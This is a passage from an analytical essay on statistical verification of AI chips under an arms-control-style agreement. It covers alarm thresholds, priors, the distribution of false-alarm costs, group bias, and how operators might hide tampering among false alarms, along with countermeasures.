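Doubt about that monitor also had a large effect. If inspectors found no tampering, the chance of a green light ranged from 56% with a working monitor to 79% with a broken one. Moving several of the experts' assumptions about the plutonium's composition up or down by five percentage points only shifted that chance between 66% and 71%. The number of devices examined mattered more. When inspectors were fairly good at recognising tampering, examining five devices instead of one raised the chance of finding it from 11–15% to 18–25%.

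These percentages don't describe real inspections, because the researchers chose some inputs arbitrarily and used no real weapons data. The bounds also don't indicate which of the possible values are likely. The chip verifier still needs some judgment to set the range for the prior, because if the prior could be anything from zero to 100%, the posterior could be too.

With narrower limits on the prior, the method can show that a decision doesn't depend on its exact value. For the chip that scored 4, a prior between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 gives a probability of tampering between 3% and 75%. Every value in that range justifies a closer look and none meets the 90% standard for an accusation, so the verifier can act without settling on a prior. Within these limits, the prior affects whether to raise an alarm only for chips that score between 2.00 and 3.15, about 2% of the fleet.

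### Who pays for each error

The cost ratio in the formula combines losses that fall on different people. An honest operator bears most of the loss from a false alarm, through interrupted work and a damaged reputation, and the verifier pays for the inspectors. When the verifier misses a tampered chip, the loss falls on the public or the other parties to the agreement.

A verifier that ignores the operator's share of the cost of false alarms will set its threshold too low. Suppose the operator bears nine-tenths of that cost. If the verifier counts only its own tenth, a miss will seem as bad as 10,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and the threshold will fall from 2.58 to 2.00. An honest operator with 10,000 chips would then face about 228 false alarms per check instead of 50. The agreement could correct this by making the verifier compensate operators when an inspection finds nothing. An agency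 that answers to a legislature for every missed violation has the same incentive to raise too many alarms, and compensation would at least show the cost in its budget.

Grouping operators by risk also shifts false alarms from one group to another. In the earlier example with high-risk and low-risk operators, replacing the single threshold with separate ones would cut false alarms on low-risk operators' chips from about 4,500 to 800, but raise them on high-risk operators' chips from 500 to more than 2,100. An honest company in a high-risk country would therefore face more false alarms because of how other companies there behave.

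Errors can also be more common for one group than another even when both behave identically. In a 2008 paper, Varshney and Varshney modelled a referee who can remember only a few categories of player, each with its own prior probability of committing a foul. If the referee mostly meets players from one racial group, the referee uses memory most efficiently by having more categories for that group. The referee then judges everyone else less accurately, even if both groups foul equally often and the referee has no hostile intent.

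They suggested that this could explain studies in which basketball referees called more fouls on players of another race. In their model, the explanation works only if the referee considers a missed foul worse than a wrong call. The studies can't confirm it because they don't record which players really committed fouls.

A chip verifier could easily meet the conditions of that model. An American agency would know the large American cloud companies well and might put every small foreign operator in one category. It would probably also treat misses as far worse than false alarms. Honest foreign operators might then receive more false alarms only because the agency knows them less well. The verifier could detect this by publishing how many alarms in each country turned out to be false after inspection.

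### Hiding among false alarms

Every rule that tolerates false alarms makes it easier for a dishonest operator to hide tampering. At the 2.58 threshold, tampering with three chips at a site of 1,000 would raise the expected number of alarms per check from about five to about eight. About 13% of clean sites would have eight or more by chance, so the count would not look suspicious. The operator can blame the alarms on a fault, and after dozens of false alarms the inspectors may believe it.

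This objection is serious for a verifier that looks only at totals or dismisses alarms it can't explain, but much weaker for one that follows up individual chips. The second check in the million-chip example covers every alarm for 560 units, so the operator can't rely on a tampered chip's alarm being one of many. Even if the verifier could investigate only a tenth of alarms, chosen at random each month, it would have about a 96% chance of investigating at least one of the three tampered chips within a year. This assumes that a tampered chip that triggers an alarm once will do so every month. Investigators would still need to recognise the tampering when they looked.

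An operator could also create false alarms deliberately, for example by making its network unreliable. A verifier that targets a fixed false alarm rate is especially vulnerable if it keeps adjusting its threshold to match the scores it observes. If the operator increased the spread of all its chips' scores by 50%, the verifier would have to raise its threshold from 2.58 to 3.86 to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and its detection probability would fall from 92% to 54%.

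The verifier should set its threshold using chips in its own custody, so that operators can't influence it. The agreement could also limit how many unexplained alarms an operator may have in a year and require an on-site audit of any operator that exceeds the limit, whatever the apparent cause. Some honest operators with unreliable equipment would face audits, but they could avoid them by repairing the equipment.
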